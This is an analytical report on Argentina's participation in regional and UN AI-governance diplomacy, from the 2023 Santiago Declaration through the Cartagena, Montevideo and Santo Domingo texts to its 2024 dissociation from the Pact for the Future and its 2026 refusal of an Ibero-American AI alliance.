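# Argentina in Latin American AI diplomacy: the Santiago Declaration, Montevideo and the United Nations

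## What did Argentina sign in Santiago in October 2023?

The Santiago Declaration is a non-binding text on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) that Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed in Santiago, Chile, on 23 and 24 October 2023. Argentina signed it in the last weeks of Alberto Fernández's presidency. Javier Milei, who succeeded him that December, has followed a different line in international organisations. In September 2024 his government dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a United Nations text whose annex deals partly with AI. Whether Argentina has turned away from multilateral AI governance depends partly on how much it had promised before Milei took office, and the Santiago Declaration was its main regional promise.

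### The Recommendation, the bank and the summit

The governments that met in Santiago were building on a standard they had already accepted, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021 on behalf of 193 member states. It sets out values and principles, such as privacy and human oversight, followed by eleven policy areas that run from data to health. It gives no single definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology. The adopting resolution, as printed in UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2022), recommends that states apply the provisions voluntarily, through laws or other measures, in line with their constitutional practice. The Recommendation is accompanied by a readiness assessment, which governments use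 to review their own laws and institutions, and an ethical impact assessment for particular AI systems.

The other sponsor was CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, which gave the summit technical and financial support. In May 2022, CAF and UNESCO signed a letter of intent to put the Recommendation into practice in the region and to create a Regional AI Ethics Council of national and local governments (CAF, 2022). The governments took up the plan for the council about seventeen months later.

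Chile, as host, wanted something more political. In a science ministry release carried by the news site Mediabanco (2023), Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the main aim was a common regional voice on AI in the discussions under way at the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. She hoped Chile might speak for Latin America there. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023), Etcheverry said after the signing that she expected the UN to present a proposal on AI governance by December and thought it would be historic if the region joined that work as a bloc.

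The declarations' names are easy to confuse. The Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean (2024), a meeting under ECLAC, the UN's regional economic commission, produced a different Santiago Declaration on 7 and 8 November 2024. There are also two Montevideo Declarations. Ministers agreed one in October 2024, at the second summit in the series that began in Santiago. Researchers wrote the older one, which more than 100 specialists signed in March 2023 at Khipu, a Latin American AI conference, as Mediabanco reported. The October 2023 Santiago Declaration borrows from the researchers' text, citing it in footnotes for, among other things, the complaint that people in the region should be more than suppliers of raw data and low-value manual annotation.

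### Who signed

Eighteen countries attended the opening on 23 October, by the Chilean ministry's count, and their delegations spent that afternoon negotiating the joint text. Twenty countries, those 18 plus Cuba and Ecuador, signed it the next day at La Moneda, Chile's presidential palace. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an account from the government agency that promotes foreign investment, lists the 20 as Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela.

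The published declaration has no signature page, so the list of signatories comes from these Chilean accounts. Argentina's signature is well attested because the accounts agree with each other and all include it. It is less clear who signed for Argentina. InvestChile describes those present only as ministers and officials in charge of digital and AI policy. InvestChile, the science ministry and Radio Nuevo Mundo quoted Chilean ministers and the heads of the two sponsoring organisations' delegations, but none of them named or quoted an Argentine delegate. The accounts also don't show what Argentina's delegation argued for in the negotiations, if anything.

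### What the governments promised

The *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) of the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe has fourteen opening paragraphs, eleven proclamations and a short list of decisions. The opening paragraphs make the boldest claims, but they are statements of belief and don't require anyone to act. In paragraph 8 the ministers say they are convinced that states are the privileged actors ("los actores privilegiados") for regulating technological development within an ethical framework, and that states must therefore take concrete steps to widen its benefits and reduce its risks. This strong view of the state's role is hard to square with the programme of Milei, who was then campaigning to shrink the state. In paragraph 6 the ministers also endorse the Sustainable Development Goals, with a footnote to the General Assembly resolution that contains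 the 2030 Agenda.

The same is true of paragraph 9, where the ministers stress the demand for public policies and legal rules that respect a long list of human-rights principles. Radio Nuevo Mundo treated this passage as the central part of the declaration. But the proclamation on legislation is much weaker, so anyone who reads only paragraph 9 will overestimate what the governments agreed to.

In proclamation 2, the signatories agree to begin analysing whether they need new legal frameworks and regulatory agendas for AI. They set no deadline for finishing the analysis and did not commit to legislate if they found a need, and a government that concluded it needed no AI law would still have kept its word. The analysis should take in all the human-rights principles and seek a balance between controlling risks through regulation before harm occurs and encouraging a regional innovation ecosystem.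 The Spanish is clumsy here, as the sentence ends after the first aim and innovation follows in a fragment, perhaps because of a late compromise.

Proclamation 1 is slightly more demanding. In it, the countries say they will take into account the principles and policy areas of the UNESCO Recommendation, along with its two assessment tools, when they design national policies and strategies. They also say they will involve companies, researchers and civil society in the process. "Take into account" is a weak commitment, though it commits the signatories again to a text they had accepted as voluntary two years earlier.

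Most of the remaining proclamations are aspirations. The ministers call for teaching the public about AI, monitoring its effects on workers, narrowing gender gaps, attracting investment and sharing computing infrastructure, without saying who should do what by when. Proclamation 8, which mattered most to the hosts, is also an aspiration. In it the ministers say they want the region's countries to benefit from coordinated positions on the future of AI, "in the region and in the world", so that they can make autonomous and independent decisions about the technology. They create no procedure for reaching such positions and no duty to vote or speak together at the UN.

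At the end of the declaration, the governments approved a Working Group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region, within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation. They chose Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country committed to naming an official as its contact point for the group. The governments agreed only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to assist the group for two years.

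Argentina agreed to name a contact point, a small task that an outsider could easily check. It also took on two softer tasks, doing the legal analysis and using the Recommendation as a reference. The rest of the declaration expressed shared hopes.

### The legal weight of the text

The declaration is not legally binding, and it contains no ratification clause, deadlines for national measures, monitoring or penalties. Argentina's constitution gives Congress the power to approve or reject treaties, but a ministerial declaration like this one does not need its approval. No Argentine court could enforce it against a company or a ministry, and no other signatory could bring a claim if Argentina ignored it.

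The Santiago Declaration set up a body, gave officials a reason to attend its meetings and supplied agreed wording that later summits could reuse. Other governments can also cite it against a signatory that changes course. A state that wants to leave a treaty normally has to give notice, which leaves a dated document. The declaration is not binding and has no exit clause, so after a change of government, a signatory that has lost interest can simply stop sending people. Absence from later meetings is therefore worth recording, but absence alone cannot show whether a government has rejected the text, found the trip too expensive or forgotten about it.

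### How the signature fitted the Fernández government's policy

The summit opened the day after the first round of Argentina's presidential election. Sergio Massa, Fernández's economy minister, came first and Milei second, which sent them to a run-off on 19 November. When the delegation signed, Fernández's government was nearing the end of its term, but Massa could still win the presidency.

AI ethics was already part of Argentina's diplomacy, at a senior level, before the government signed the declaration in October. On 21 and 22 March the foreign ministry held a seminar on AI in Buenos Aires with Team Europe, the joint name for the EU's delegation and the embassies of its member states. Inria Chile (2023), the Chilean branch of a French research institute that took part, listed the seminar's subjects as reliable and ethical AI, data governance, public administration and the workplace. The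 foreign minister, Santiago Cafiero, opened it, according to Mediabanco. This earlier work suggests that the signature was more than the parting gesture of an administration with little left to lose.

The government brought the UNESCO Recommendation into its own administration through *Disposición 2/2023*, dated 1 June 2023. In it, the Subsecretaría de Tecnologías de la Información, an office under the cabinet chief, approved a set of recommendations for trustworthy AI. The undersecretary, Agustina Brizio, cited the UNESCO text and Argentina's adherence to it in her reasons. She also described an Argentine vision of ethical regulatory environments, with a gender and human-rights perspective, and a wider strategy that would prioritize technological sovereignty.

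The guide, the Secretaría de Innovación Pública's *Recomendaciones para una Inteligencia Artificial Fiable* (2023), is for people who build, buy or run AI systems in the public sector. It recommends that they first assemble a mixed team, ask whether the problem needs AI at all, decide how humans will keep control, and run a "premortem", in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works out why. It then covers data, testing, security and maintenance. It also recommends that citizens have a human alternative when a public service uses AI.

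In slides from August with the same title, the Government of Argentina (2023) called this the first regulatory act on AI by the national public sector, which is a generous description of a handbook. The slides list ten ethical principles, from proportionality to adaptive governance with many stakeholders. All ten reappear in the same order in paragraph 9 of the Santiago Declaration, with gender equality, accessibility and information security added between them. The lists overlap because both derive from UNESCO, not because of Argentina's influence. Still, Argentina's delegates in October were signing principles that their government had already recommended to its own civil servants.

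The government also took a step towards broader rules on 7 September, when the cabinet chief's office (Jefatura de Gabinete de Ministros, 2023) issued *Decisión Administrativa 750/2023*, creating an interministerial working group on AI. Its nine members, which included the foreign, defence, economy and science ministries, were to design a comprehensive strategy for the executive. In its reasons for the decision, the government called it a priority to move ahead with the regulatory frameworks needed to limit AI's unwanted effects. This position was firmer than proclamation 2, in which the region's governments left open whether new frameworks were necessary. However, the group had no budget of its own and had existed for barely three months when the government changed.

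Congress showed some interest too. The lower house's science committee was considering a resolution to welcome the researchers' Montevideo Declaration, according to an order paper printed on the same day in September (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2023).

The Fernández government's last international step on AI came after Santiago and on paper went further than the Santiago Declaration. On 16 November 2023, at a meeting of the European AI Alliance in Madrid, Argentina joined Chile, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay in a declaration with five EU states: Belgium, Estonia, Germany, Slovenia and Spain. According to the Spanish government's account, La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI between Europe, Latin America* (2023), the signatories agreed to work towards convergence of their AI policies and regulatory frameworks ahead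 of a summit in Colombia in 2025. They also agreed to exchange regulatory measures, encourage AI in Spanish, Portuguese and other EU languages, and set up controlled environments where start-ups could test their systems.

Nothing in the Santiago text is as pointed as the word "convergence". The EU was then in final negotiations on its AI Act, which places duties on companies according to the risk of each use, and Spain was leading those talks as holder of the EU Council presidency. Spain had also promoted the Madrid declaration and had reason to present it as support for the European model, so its summary may overstate the commitments. Even so, a government that wanted to distance itself from regulation would probably not have signed.

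Milei won the run-off three days later and took office on 10 December. The Working Group's first meeting, which Chile was to call by mid-2024, would fall during his term.

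## Did Argentina stay in the regional process under Milei?

Under Milei, Argentina at first stayed in the regional AI process. In August 2024, eight months into his term, it signed a declaration in Cartagena, Colombia, that built on the Santiago text. Its later participation is less certain. Argentina is missing from a published list of countries at the Montevideo summit of October 2024, and its part in the Santo Domingo summit of June 2026 is unconfirmed. Its clearest refusal, in Madrid in November 2026, concerned an AI alliance outside the process that UNESCO and CAF support.

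### The parliamentary summit in Buenos Aires

Six months after Milei took office, Argentina's Congress hosted a regional meeting on AI. On 13 and 14 June 2024, 30 parliamentarians from eight Latin American countries met in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Cumbre Regional de Parlamentarios* (2024). The forum, which the UN convenes to discuss internet policy, organised the summit with the Chamber. The participants wanted to discuss suitable regulatory frameworks and move towards a common regional position on AI. In the Internet Governance Forum's *Working Document from the Regional Summit of Parliamentarians* (2024), they called the meeting unprecedented and acknowledged the Chamber's role in organising it.

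This is weak evidence about Milei's own policy. The executive runs Argentina's foreign affairs, and the parliamentarians could not commit their governments to anything. Milei's party also held only a small minority of seats in the Chamber, although a party member presided over it.

### The Cartagena Declaration

The Cartagena meeting is better evidence, because the delegations there represented governments. Colombia hosted ministers and senior officials on 8 and 9 August 2024. The *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), published by Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC, lists Argentina among the 17 countries at the meeting. The others were Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Guyana, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname and Uruguay from South America; Costa Rica, Guatemala, Honduras and Panama from Central America; and Cuba, Curaçao and the Dominican Republic from the Caribbean.

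Strictly, that list shows who attended, though later paragraphs refer to "signatory countries". Digital Policy Alert's *Argentina*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records Argentina's signature on 9 August. It counts 16 signatories, leaving out Cuba, while the OECD's *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026) counts all 17, but both include Argentina.

The Cartagena meeting was a Colombian initiative, not one of the formal UNESCO summits, as the OECD points out. But the ministers tied it closely to those summits in paragraph 2, where they stressed the importance of the process that began in Santiago, its Working Group, and the roadmap that governments were preparing for Montevideo. By signing, Milei's government accepted a process it had inherited from Fernández.

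Most of the commitments are as soft as those in the Santiago Declaration. The governments agreed to exchange information and good practice on computing capacity, AI in public services, and training for workers and students. They also agreed to share experience in building advanced models in Spanish and Portuguese, with data that take account of the region's cultures. They reaffirmed their commitment to governance frameworks that encourage innovation and respect human rights, including the protection of personal data.

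A few passages are surprising given the Milei government's positions. In paragraph 5.4, the signatories undertook to encourage AI applications that help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals, the core of the 2030 Agenda, which Milei's government rejects. In paragraph 5.13, they agreed to promote dialogue "con el fin de acordar posiciones coordinadas" (in order to agree coordinated positions) in international forums on AI. This went a little further than in Santiago, where they had only hoped for coordinated positions. About six weeks later, Argentina broke with most of its neighbours at the UN.

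The signatories recognised the importance of digital cooperation in the context of the Global Digital Compact, which the UN was due to adopt that September, and presented their meeting as a contribution to it. They didn't promise to support the final text, which was still under negotiation, so Argentina could reject the Compact in September without breaking a commitment. Even so, Argentina's signature in August is hard to reconcile with a fixed policy of refusing any text that mentions the Sustainable Development Goals or a UN process on AI. Perhaps the officials who handled the Cartagena text had no firm instructions from the president's office, or perhaps the government thought the text too weak to be worth opposing.

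Another possibility is that Argentina signed with a reservation. Cuba did. In paragraph 4 the ministers thank several international organisations, and a footnote records Cuba's objection that some of these organisations do not represent every country in the region. A separate note mark follows the words "equidad de género" (gender equity) in paragraph 3. Governments often use such notes to object to a phrase, and Argentina has refused texts with similar language elsewhere. But neither the wording of this note nor the government that asked for it has been confirmed. The OECD's summary mentions no Argentine reservation, but it also omits Cuba's, so it does not show whether Argentina made one. A reservation about gender equity would have left the commitments on AI intact.

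### What Montevideo decided

The second ministerial summit in the Santiago series met on 3 and 4 October 2024, eleven days after the UN adopted the Pact for the Future. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the ministers approved a roadmap with five priority areas:

- governance and regulation
- skills and the future of work
- protection of vulnerable groups
- climate change, the environment and sustainability
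- infrastructure

Each area had its own products and activities. The ministers asked the Working Group to coordinate this work, propose revisions and draft its own terms of reference. They thanked Chile for leading the group and passed the leadership to Uruguay, while UNESCO and CAF offered to keep supporting the group as technical secretariat. The ministers also made the summit annual.

The ministers also promised to coordinate with other regional efforts, including eLAC, the digital agenda that governments pursue through ECLAC. They wanted to avoid duplication, which was a risk because governments in the region had already agreed on two AI declarations within a year.

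The new arrangements put little pressure on national policy. The ministers described the roadmap's priority challenges as guidelines and emphasised that each country could set policy according to its own interests, priorities and circumstances. A government that disliked regulation could have accepted that clause. Milei's government would have found other parts harder to accept, such as the priority on climate change and the aim of strengthening the region's "digital sovereignty".

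The Montevideo Declaration doesn't show whether Argentina attended, because it has no country list and no reservations. The best available list, in the OECD's *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, has 15 countries: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Argentina is not among them, but the OECD introduces the names with "Countries include", so the list may be incomplete.

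If the list is complete, seven of the 20 countries that signed in Santiago were absent: Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname and Venezuela. So were five of the 17 that had met in Cartagena only two months earlier. Most of these governments had no known dispute with the UN over AI, and small delegations miss meetings for routine reasons. Such reasons are less likely to explain Argentina's absence, since Montevideo is a short ferry trip from Buenos Aires and the summit came within days of Argentina's break with the Pact for the Future. The timing makes a deliberate absence plausible but doesn't prove it.

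At the Ibero-American summit in Cuenca, Ecuador, in November 2024, 18 of the 19 delegations backed the final document and Argentina did not, according to OnCubaNews' *Argentina coloca la nota discordante en el coro iberoamericano de naciones*. The document's subjects included gender equity, climate change, the 2030 Agenda and the US embargo on Cuba. Ecuador's foreign minister, Gabriela Sommerfeld, had to explain that the declaration came "within the framework of the summit" and not from the summit itself. Argentina's absence from a list of participants in Montevideo is much weaker evidence of opposition than this public refusal to back a text.

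### The Santo Domingo summit

The governments held the third summit in the Dominican Republic on 25 and 26 June 2026, about 20 months after Montevideo, although they had planned to meet every year. According to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), they approved a new 12-month roadmap for 2026–2027 with the same five areas, which they presented as a shift from planning to implementation.

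Its planned outputs are more concrete than anything in the Santiago text. They include a regional group of specialists on disinformation and AI, a rapid-response playbook for incidents, and a regional standard for data infrastructure. The governments also plan an open online course on taking gender into account in AI policy, which Argentina's government would probably be reluctant to support. They made the Working Group a permanent body to monitor and update the roadmap. The Dominican Republic took over the group's presidency for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

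Argentina's participation is unconfirmed. *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), an article by the science news service SciDev.Net, reports that delegates from more than 20 countries met, but it does not name the countries. Latin America and the Caribbean has 33 sovereign states, so Argentina may or may not have been among them. The only Argentine quoted in the article, Luciana Benotti, did not attend and was not speaking for Milei's government. Benotti, who works on language models at the National University of Córdoba, warned that AI was worsening the exploitation of workers and said that regional coordination on the problem would be very necessary.

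Argentina's place in the Working Group is just as uncertain. In Montevideo, the ministers thanked the national contact points for their work on the first roadmap but did not name them or their countries. Argentina may have had an official in the group then and may have one now, or its participation may have lapsed without an announcement.

### The refusal in Madrid

Argentina's position is much clearer in the Ibero-American community, which consists of Spain, Portugal, Andorra and 19 Latin American states. Its membership overlaps with that of the UNESCO and CAF summits, but it has its own secretariat, and Spain plays a strong role in it. On 3 November 2026, its ministers for digital policy met in Madrid and agreed a political declaration on AI and a plan for an Ibero-American AI alliance. According to La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital*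 (2026), an EFE news agency report, Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from both.

Three years earlier in the same city, Argentina under Fernández had joined the declaration on regulatory convergence with EU states. The declaration it refused in 2026 was less demanding. The ministers set out thirteen priorities for safe, ethical and responsible AI, including age-appropriate digital environments and action against fraud and impersonation. La Prensa reported that they also agreed that cooperation should be "gradual, voluntary and flexible" and should respect each country's sovereignty, laws and priorities.

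The alliance is a practical project with three parts, which Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) describes in some detail:

- **Data.** Members will build a shared data space for AI systems of public interest. It will be federated, meaning that each country keeps its own data and decides what to share and on what terms.
- **Language models.** Members will work on a common technical base that each can adapt to its own languages and needs. They will draw on existing projects such as Spain's ALIA, Portugal's AMALIA, Brazil's SoberanIA and Latam GPT, which Chile promotes.
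- **Computing power.** Members will match projects that need computing capacity with facilities that have it to spare. They do not have to build new regional infrastructure.

Countries that join must contribute money or resources in kind. ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026), another EFE report, states that the voluntary contributions are up to €500,000 a year and that 20 countries backed the launch.

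The heads of state and government then considered the alliance when they met in Madrid on 4 and 5 November. Milei attended, and his government held to its position. Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026) reported that Argentina dissociated itself from the AI alliance and from two charters, one on academic mobility and one on care and support. Paraguay also opted out of the AI agreement. Argentina, Colombia, Costa Rica and Paraguay did not support a separate paragraph rejecting coercion contrary to international law.

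In Madrid, Argentina joined the other 21 countries in adopting a new network for disaster risk reduction and civil protection, with plans for an early-warning system and an emergency-response mechanism, Europa Press reported. It rejected other new forms of multilateral cooperation, including the one on AI. In Cuenca two years earlier, it had withheld its support from the whole final document. Andrés Allamand, the Ibero-American secretary general, called Argentina's objections in Madrid "absolutely normal" and said that there was consensus on the core of the declaration.

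Argentina probably refused the alliance for political reasons. Money is an unlikely reason, because joining was voluntary and a government could have approved the alliance's creation without joining or paying. The alliance also does not require its members to regulate AI. Óscar López, the Spanish minister who hosted the meeting, presented the two texts as a way for the region to converge on "sovereign, ethical and trustworthy" AI, and Milei may have disliked the prospect of governments pooling public resources to develop technology. Milei's relations with Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, were also poor, but Paraguay rejected the same agreement, which suggests that the quarrel with Sánchez is not the whole explanation. Argentina also rejected the charters on academic mobility and care, so its objection was probably not specific to AI.

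The refusal still marks a change from August 2024. In Cartagena, Argentina had agreed to share good practice in building Spanish and Portuguese models, exchange experience of AI in public services and encourage cooperation on computing capacity. The alliance has much the same aims but adds a budget and a structure. Milei's government had accepted these aims in a regional declaration, but it would not endorse a new institution to pursue them, even though joining was optional.

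Argentina did not leave the process that began in Santiago when it refused the alliance in Madrid. Paraguay also refused, and it is on the OECD's list for Montevideo. A country can take part in the UNESCO and CAF summits without supporting the Ibero-American project, and Argentina can still join the alliance if this government or a later one changes its mind.

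## What did Argentina reject at the UN in September 2024?

On 22 September 2024, about six weeks after signing the Cartagena Declaration, Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future. The Pact's first annex, the Global Digital Compact, contains the UN's broadest set of commitments on AI, so Argentina rejected those too. Milei and his foreign minister, Diana Mondino, gave reasons in New York that had very little to do with AI, mainly objections to the 2030 Agenda and to a UN that they thought had begun telling governments how their citizens should live.

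### The Pact and the Global Digital Compact

The Pact lists 56 actions that governments agreed to at the Summit of the Future in New York. They cover sustainable development, peace and security, science and technology, young people and future generations, and the reform of global institutions. According to the United Nations' summary of the day's meetings, *World Leaders Pledge Bold Action to Protect Present, Future Generations*, the General Assembly began the text by committing itself to ambitious action on the 2030 Agenda, then promised a more representative Security Council, more development finance and progress on gender equality. Milei's government would have objected to much of this even if the Pact had contained nothing on technology.

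The main text covers AI in a commitment by governments to manage new technologies responsibly, but most of the detail is in the Global Digital Compact. The Compact has five objectives: closing digital divides, spreading the benefits of the digital economy, keeping the online world open and safe, improving data governance, and strengthening the international governance of AI.

Much of the AI section is general. In it, governments promise to study where AI is heading, make their different approaches to governing it more compatible, and promote transparency and human oversight. They also promise to help developing countries build and use AI systems, and they ask the UN secretary-general for ideas on voluntary funding. The most specific commitments in the Compact, which the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024) includes as an annex, are to create two new UN processes:

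- **An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.** Its experts, drawn from different disciplines and regions, would assess the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects.
- **A Global Dialogue on AI Governance.** Governments and others with a stake in AI would meet alongside existing UN conferences to discuss how to govern it.

The Compact gives neither process the power to regulate companies or states. Governments left the details, including how to choose the panel's members, to later negotiations in the General Assembly. *Summit of the Future Highlights* (Mwangi, Bullon-Cassis and Davenport, 2024) reported that António Guterres, the secretary-general, nevertheless called the result the first "truly universal agreement" on AI governance. At least two governments, Argentina's and Russia's, said they were not part of that agreement.

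### The vote on 22 September

Russia opened the summit's first session by proposing an amendment to the Pact stating that the UN should not intervene in matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction and should avoid duplicating work. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and Mexico and Cameroon supported the motion. Mexico's delegate complained that the amendment had never come up in the negotiations, and added that his own country had given up amendments it wanted to propose.

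The Assembly passed the Congolese motion by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Russia, Sudan and Syria voted against it. The Assembly then adopted the Pact, with both annexes, without a vote.

The 143 countries therefore voted to set the Russian amendment aside, and there is no tally of support for the Pact itself. Many accounts get this wrong. *Pacto del futuro*, an editorial in the Buenos Aires newspaper La Nación, described the Pact as adopted by acclamation and then credited it with the backing of 143 countries. Mwangi and colleagues, who cover UN negotiations for a specialist bulletin, came closer but described the vote as one on the amendment.

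Argentina did not take part in the vote. Bill 5506-D-2024, filed in Argentina's Chamber of Deputies (2024), lists Argentina among 28 absent countries. That matches the vote count, since 143, 7 and 15 add up to 165, which leaves 28 of the UN's 193 members. El Cronista, a business newspaper, also reported that Argentina missed the vote. "Absent" means only that a country cast no vote. Venezuela is on the same list, although its delegate had just spoken against the Congolese motion.

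Either vote would have been awkward for Argentina. Voting for the motion would have helped the Pact pass, while voting against it would have put Argentina beside Russia and Iran, defending an amendment on national sovereignty, a cause close to Milei's own. Mondino met Ukraine's new foreign minister that same day and spoke of shared values, so voting with Russia would have been especially embarrassing. This may explain why Argentina did not vote, but 27 other countries did not vote either, and some probably had more ordinary reasons.

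### What dissociation does

Any delegation in the Assembly can ask for a vote on a text and then vote no. One that doesn't want to go that far can let the text pass without a vote and state that it dissociates itself from all or part of it, as Argentina did.

The UN confirmed to the Argentine fact-checkers at Chequeado that all member states, including Argentina, had adopted the Pact, and that each could then dissociate itself in its statement at the summit (*Pact for the future*, 2024). Chequeado found no immediate legal consequences, because the Pact is not binding, but experts told it that the decision could affect Argentina's role in international debates on subjects such as development and security.

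Argentina's dissociation mainly serves as a record of its objection. If another government later cites the Pact as something every country accepted, Argentina can point to that record. Argentina remained in the UN and could still attend meetings held under the Pact, and the text stayed the same for everyone else.

Mondino stated Argentina's position most clearly outside the chamber, in a social media post declaring that Argentina was dissociating itself from the Pact. In the chamber, she spoke of reservations and objections to "many points" and of taking "a separate path", then added that these objections were no obstacle for Argentina. The United Nations summary of her speech doesn't mention the objections or the dissociation. It reports only her remark that the Pact is a set of non-binding aspirations that each state can interpret for itself.

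Milei removed most of the doubt two days later, when he told the General Assembly that he wished to express Argentina's dissent "officially". He also invited other free nations to join in that dissent.

Russia's delegation had already distanced itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Global Digital Compact, according to remarks quoted by the Russian news agency TASS. Mondino was less explicit, referring only to the Pact "and its annexes". That phrase covers the Compact but doesn't indicate what her government disliked in it.

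### The reasons Mondino and Milei gave

Mondino's speech was conciliatory in places. According to Argentina's Foreign Ministry in *UN General Assembly* (2024), she presented economic freedom, private property and trade as better ways to end hunger than declarations. She gave three reasons for Argentina's separate path: many points in the documents conflicted with its new agenda, work on them had started in 2022 under another administration, and other governments had "not always" taken Argentina's constructive proposals into account.

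The complaint about timing is only partly convincing. Namibia and Germany led the talks on the Pact, and Namibia's president said the talks had taken 18 months. By that count, they began around March 2023, and Milei was in office for about half of that time. The complaint is even weaker for the Compact. The diplomats leading those talks published a draft structure in February 2024, two months after he became president, so his government could comment on the text almost from the start.

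Her complaint about the proposals is harder to judge because she did not identify any of them in the extracts the ministry published. They may have concerned the 2030 Agenda or gender, where the government's objections are well known, rather than technology.

Milei was much harsher in his speech on 24 September. *Truth-Telling at Turtle Bay* (2024), an admiring blog post from the Council on Foreign Relations, reproduces the speech in English. He praised the UN's first decades, when in his view it kept the peace and let countries trade, but said it had since become a "multi-tentacled Leviathan" that imposed an ideological agenda on its members. He called the 2030 Agenda a supranational government programme, "socialist in nature", and said the Summit of the Future was taking the UN further in the same direction.

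He supported this with many grievances, including pandemic lockdowns, net-zero policies, Cuba's and Venezuela's seats on the Human Rights Council, votes against Israel, and the UN's failure to stop Russia's war in Ukraine. He argued that governments only make poverty and discrimination worse when they try to end them by law. He said Argentina would not support restrictions on individual freedom or trade, however broad the consensus behind them.

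Milei described the Pact correctly on the central point. It was meant to speed up the 2030 Agenda, so a government that rejects the Agenda has a consistent reason to reject the Pact. Some of his supporters went further. According to El Litoral, a newspaper in Santa Fe, semi-official pro-government voices claimed on social media that the Pact simply extended the Agenda to 2045, a date the Pact does not set, and officials shared their posts.

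### How much of this concerned AI?

Milei did not mention AI, digital platforms or data in his speech, and the long extracts from Mondino's speech refer to them only where she mentions the annexes. Milei's general principle, that Argentina would oppose limits on freedom and trade, could apply to AI rules, but he did not make that connection.

The idea that the government was rejecting AI regulation comes mostly from press coverage. El Marplatense's *Qué es el Pacto del Futuro* said the Pact's digital annex raised the need to regulate social networks, technology companies and AI. That is a fair summary of the annex's aims, but it makes the AI section sound stricter than it is. The same article reported that Nahuel Sotelo, the secretary of worship and civilisation, accompanied Mondino to New York and had been appointed to wreck Argentine participation in the 2030 Agenda. An official with that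 brief had reason to oppose the Pact whether or not it mentioned AI.

There is little sign that Argentina raised a more specific objection in the Compact negotiations. Digital Watch, a service that follows internet policy, compiled the positions that governments took in talks on 29 February 2024. Its *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) attributes nothing to Argentina, though it does not claim to be complete. Among other Latin American countries, Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic wanted AI and biotechnology at the front of the Compact, and El Salvador wanted a coordinated system of AI governance in which the UN could play a key role. The summary lists only Russia as disputing the urgent need for supranational bodies to regulate AI, which is the objection one might have expected from Milei.

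On 7 October 2024, the Assembly held a debate in which Argentina and other governments could record further views on the Pact and its annexes. No Argentine speaker appears in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Political Declaration on Antimicrobial Resistance*, which covers the debate, though this too is a summary. Argentina may have raised concerns about AI in closed talks. In public, it seems to have rejected the Compact for being attached to the Pact.

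### A non-binding threat to sovereignty

The best argument against Milei's case came from his own foreign minister, Mondino. She told the Assembly that agendas like the Pact are not legally binding, and that each state may carry them out according to its own circumstances, policies and priorities. She cited the Assembly's resolution 70/1, the 2030 Agenda. Two days later Milei described that agenda as supranational government, although it contains the protection for national policy that Mondino had relied on. Under a similar clause in the Compact, governments are to implement it in line with their own priorities and laws.

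Argentina could therefore have accepted the Compact without giving up any legal power over AI. It could have skipped the dialogue, declined to fund anything and passed no AI law. It could also have objected more narrowly. In the October debate, Iran's delegate said her country was not committed to the parts of the Pact that conflicted with its national priorities and laws, and the United States accepted the Pact while opposing particular ideas on development finance. A similar reservation would have let Argentina reject the passages on the 2030 Agenda and accept those on AI.

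The government can reasonably reply that diplomats can reuse the wording of a non-binding text in later negotiations, as with the Santiago Declaration. This happened with the Compact within a year. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set up the AI panel and dialogue in August 2025, begins by recalling the Pact and its digital annex. A government that had kept quiet in 2024 would have found it harder to argue in 2025 that it had never agreed to the idea.

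Still, the reply justifies recording an objection more than it does Milei's language. Argentina's dissociation did not stop the new bodies from being created, and a government worried about how they would turn out could have influenced them more by joining the negotiations.

Argentina used its dissociation from the Pact this way in 2025 at UN-Habitat, the UN's programme for cities. In *Intervención de Argentina*, the government's statement to the programme's executive board, the delegate joined the consensus on the resolutions before the board and endorsed the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The delegate then recalled the dissociation and reserved Argentina's position on every paragraph that mentioned the Pact, the 2030 Agenda, the Sustainable Development Goals or the New Urban Agenda, a UN plan for cities. The reservation also covered any paragraph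 that went against life, liberty and private property, which could apply to almost anything.

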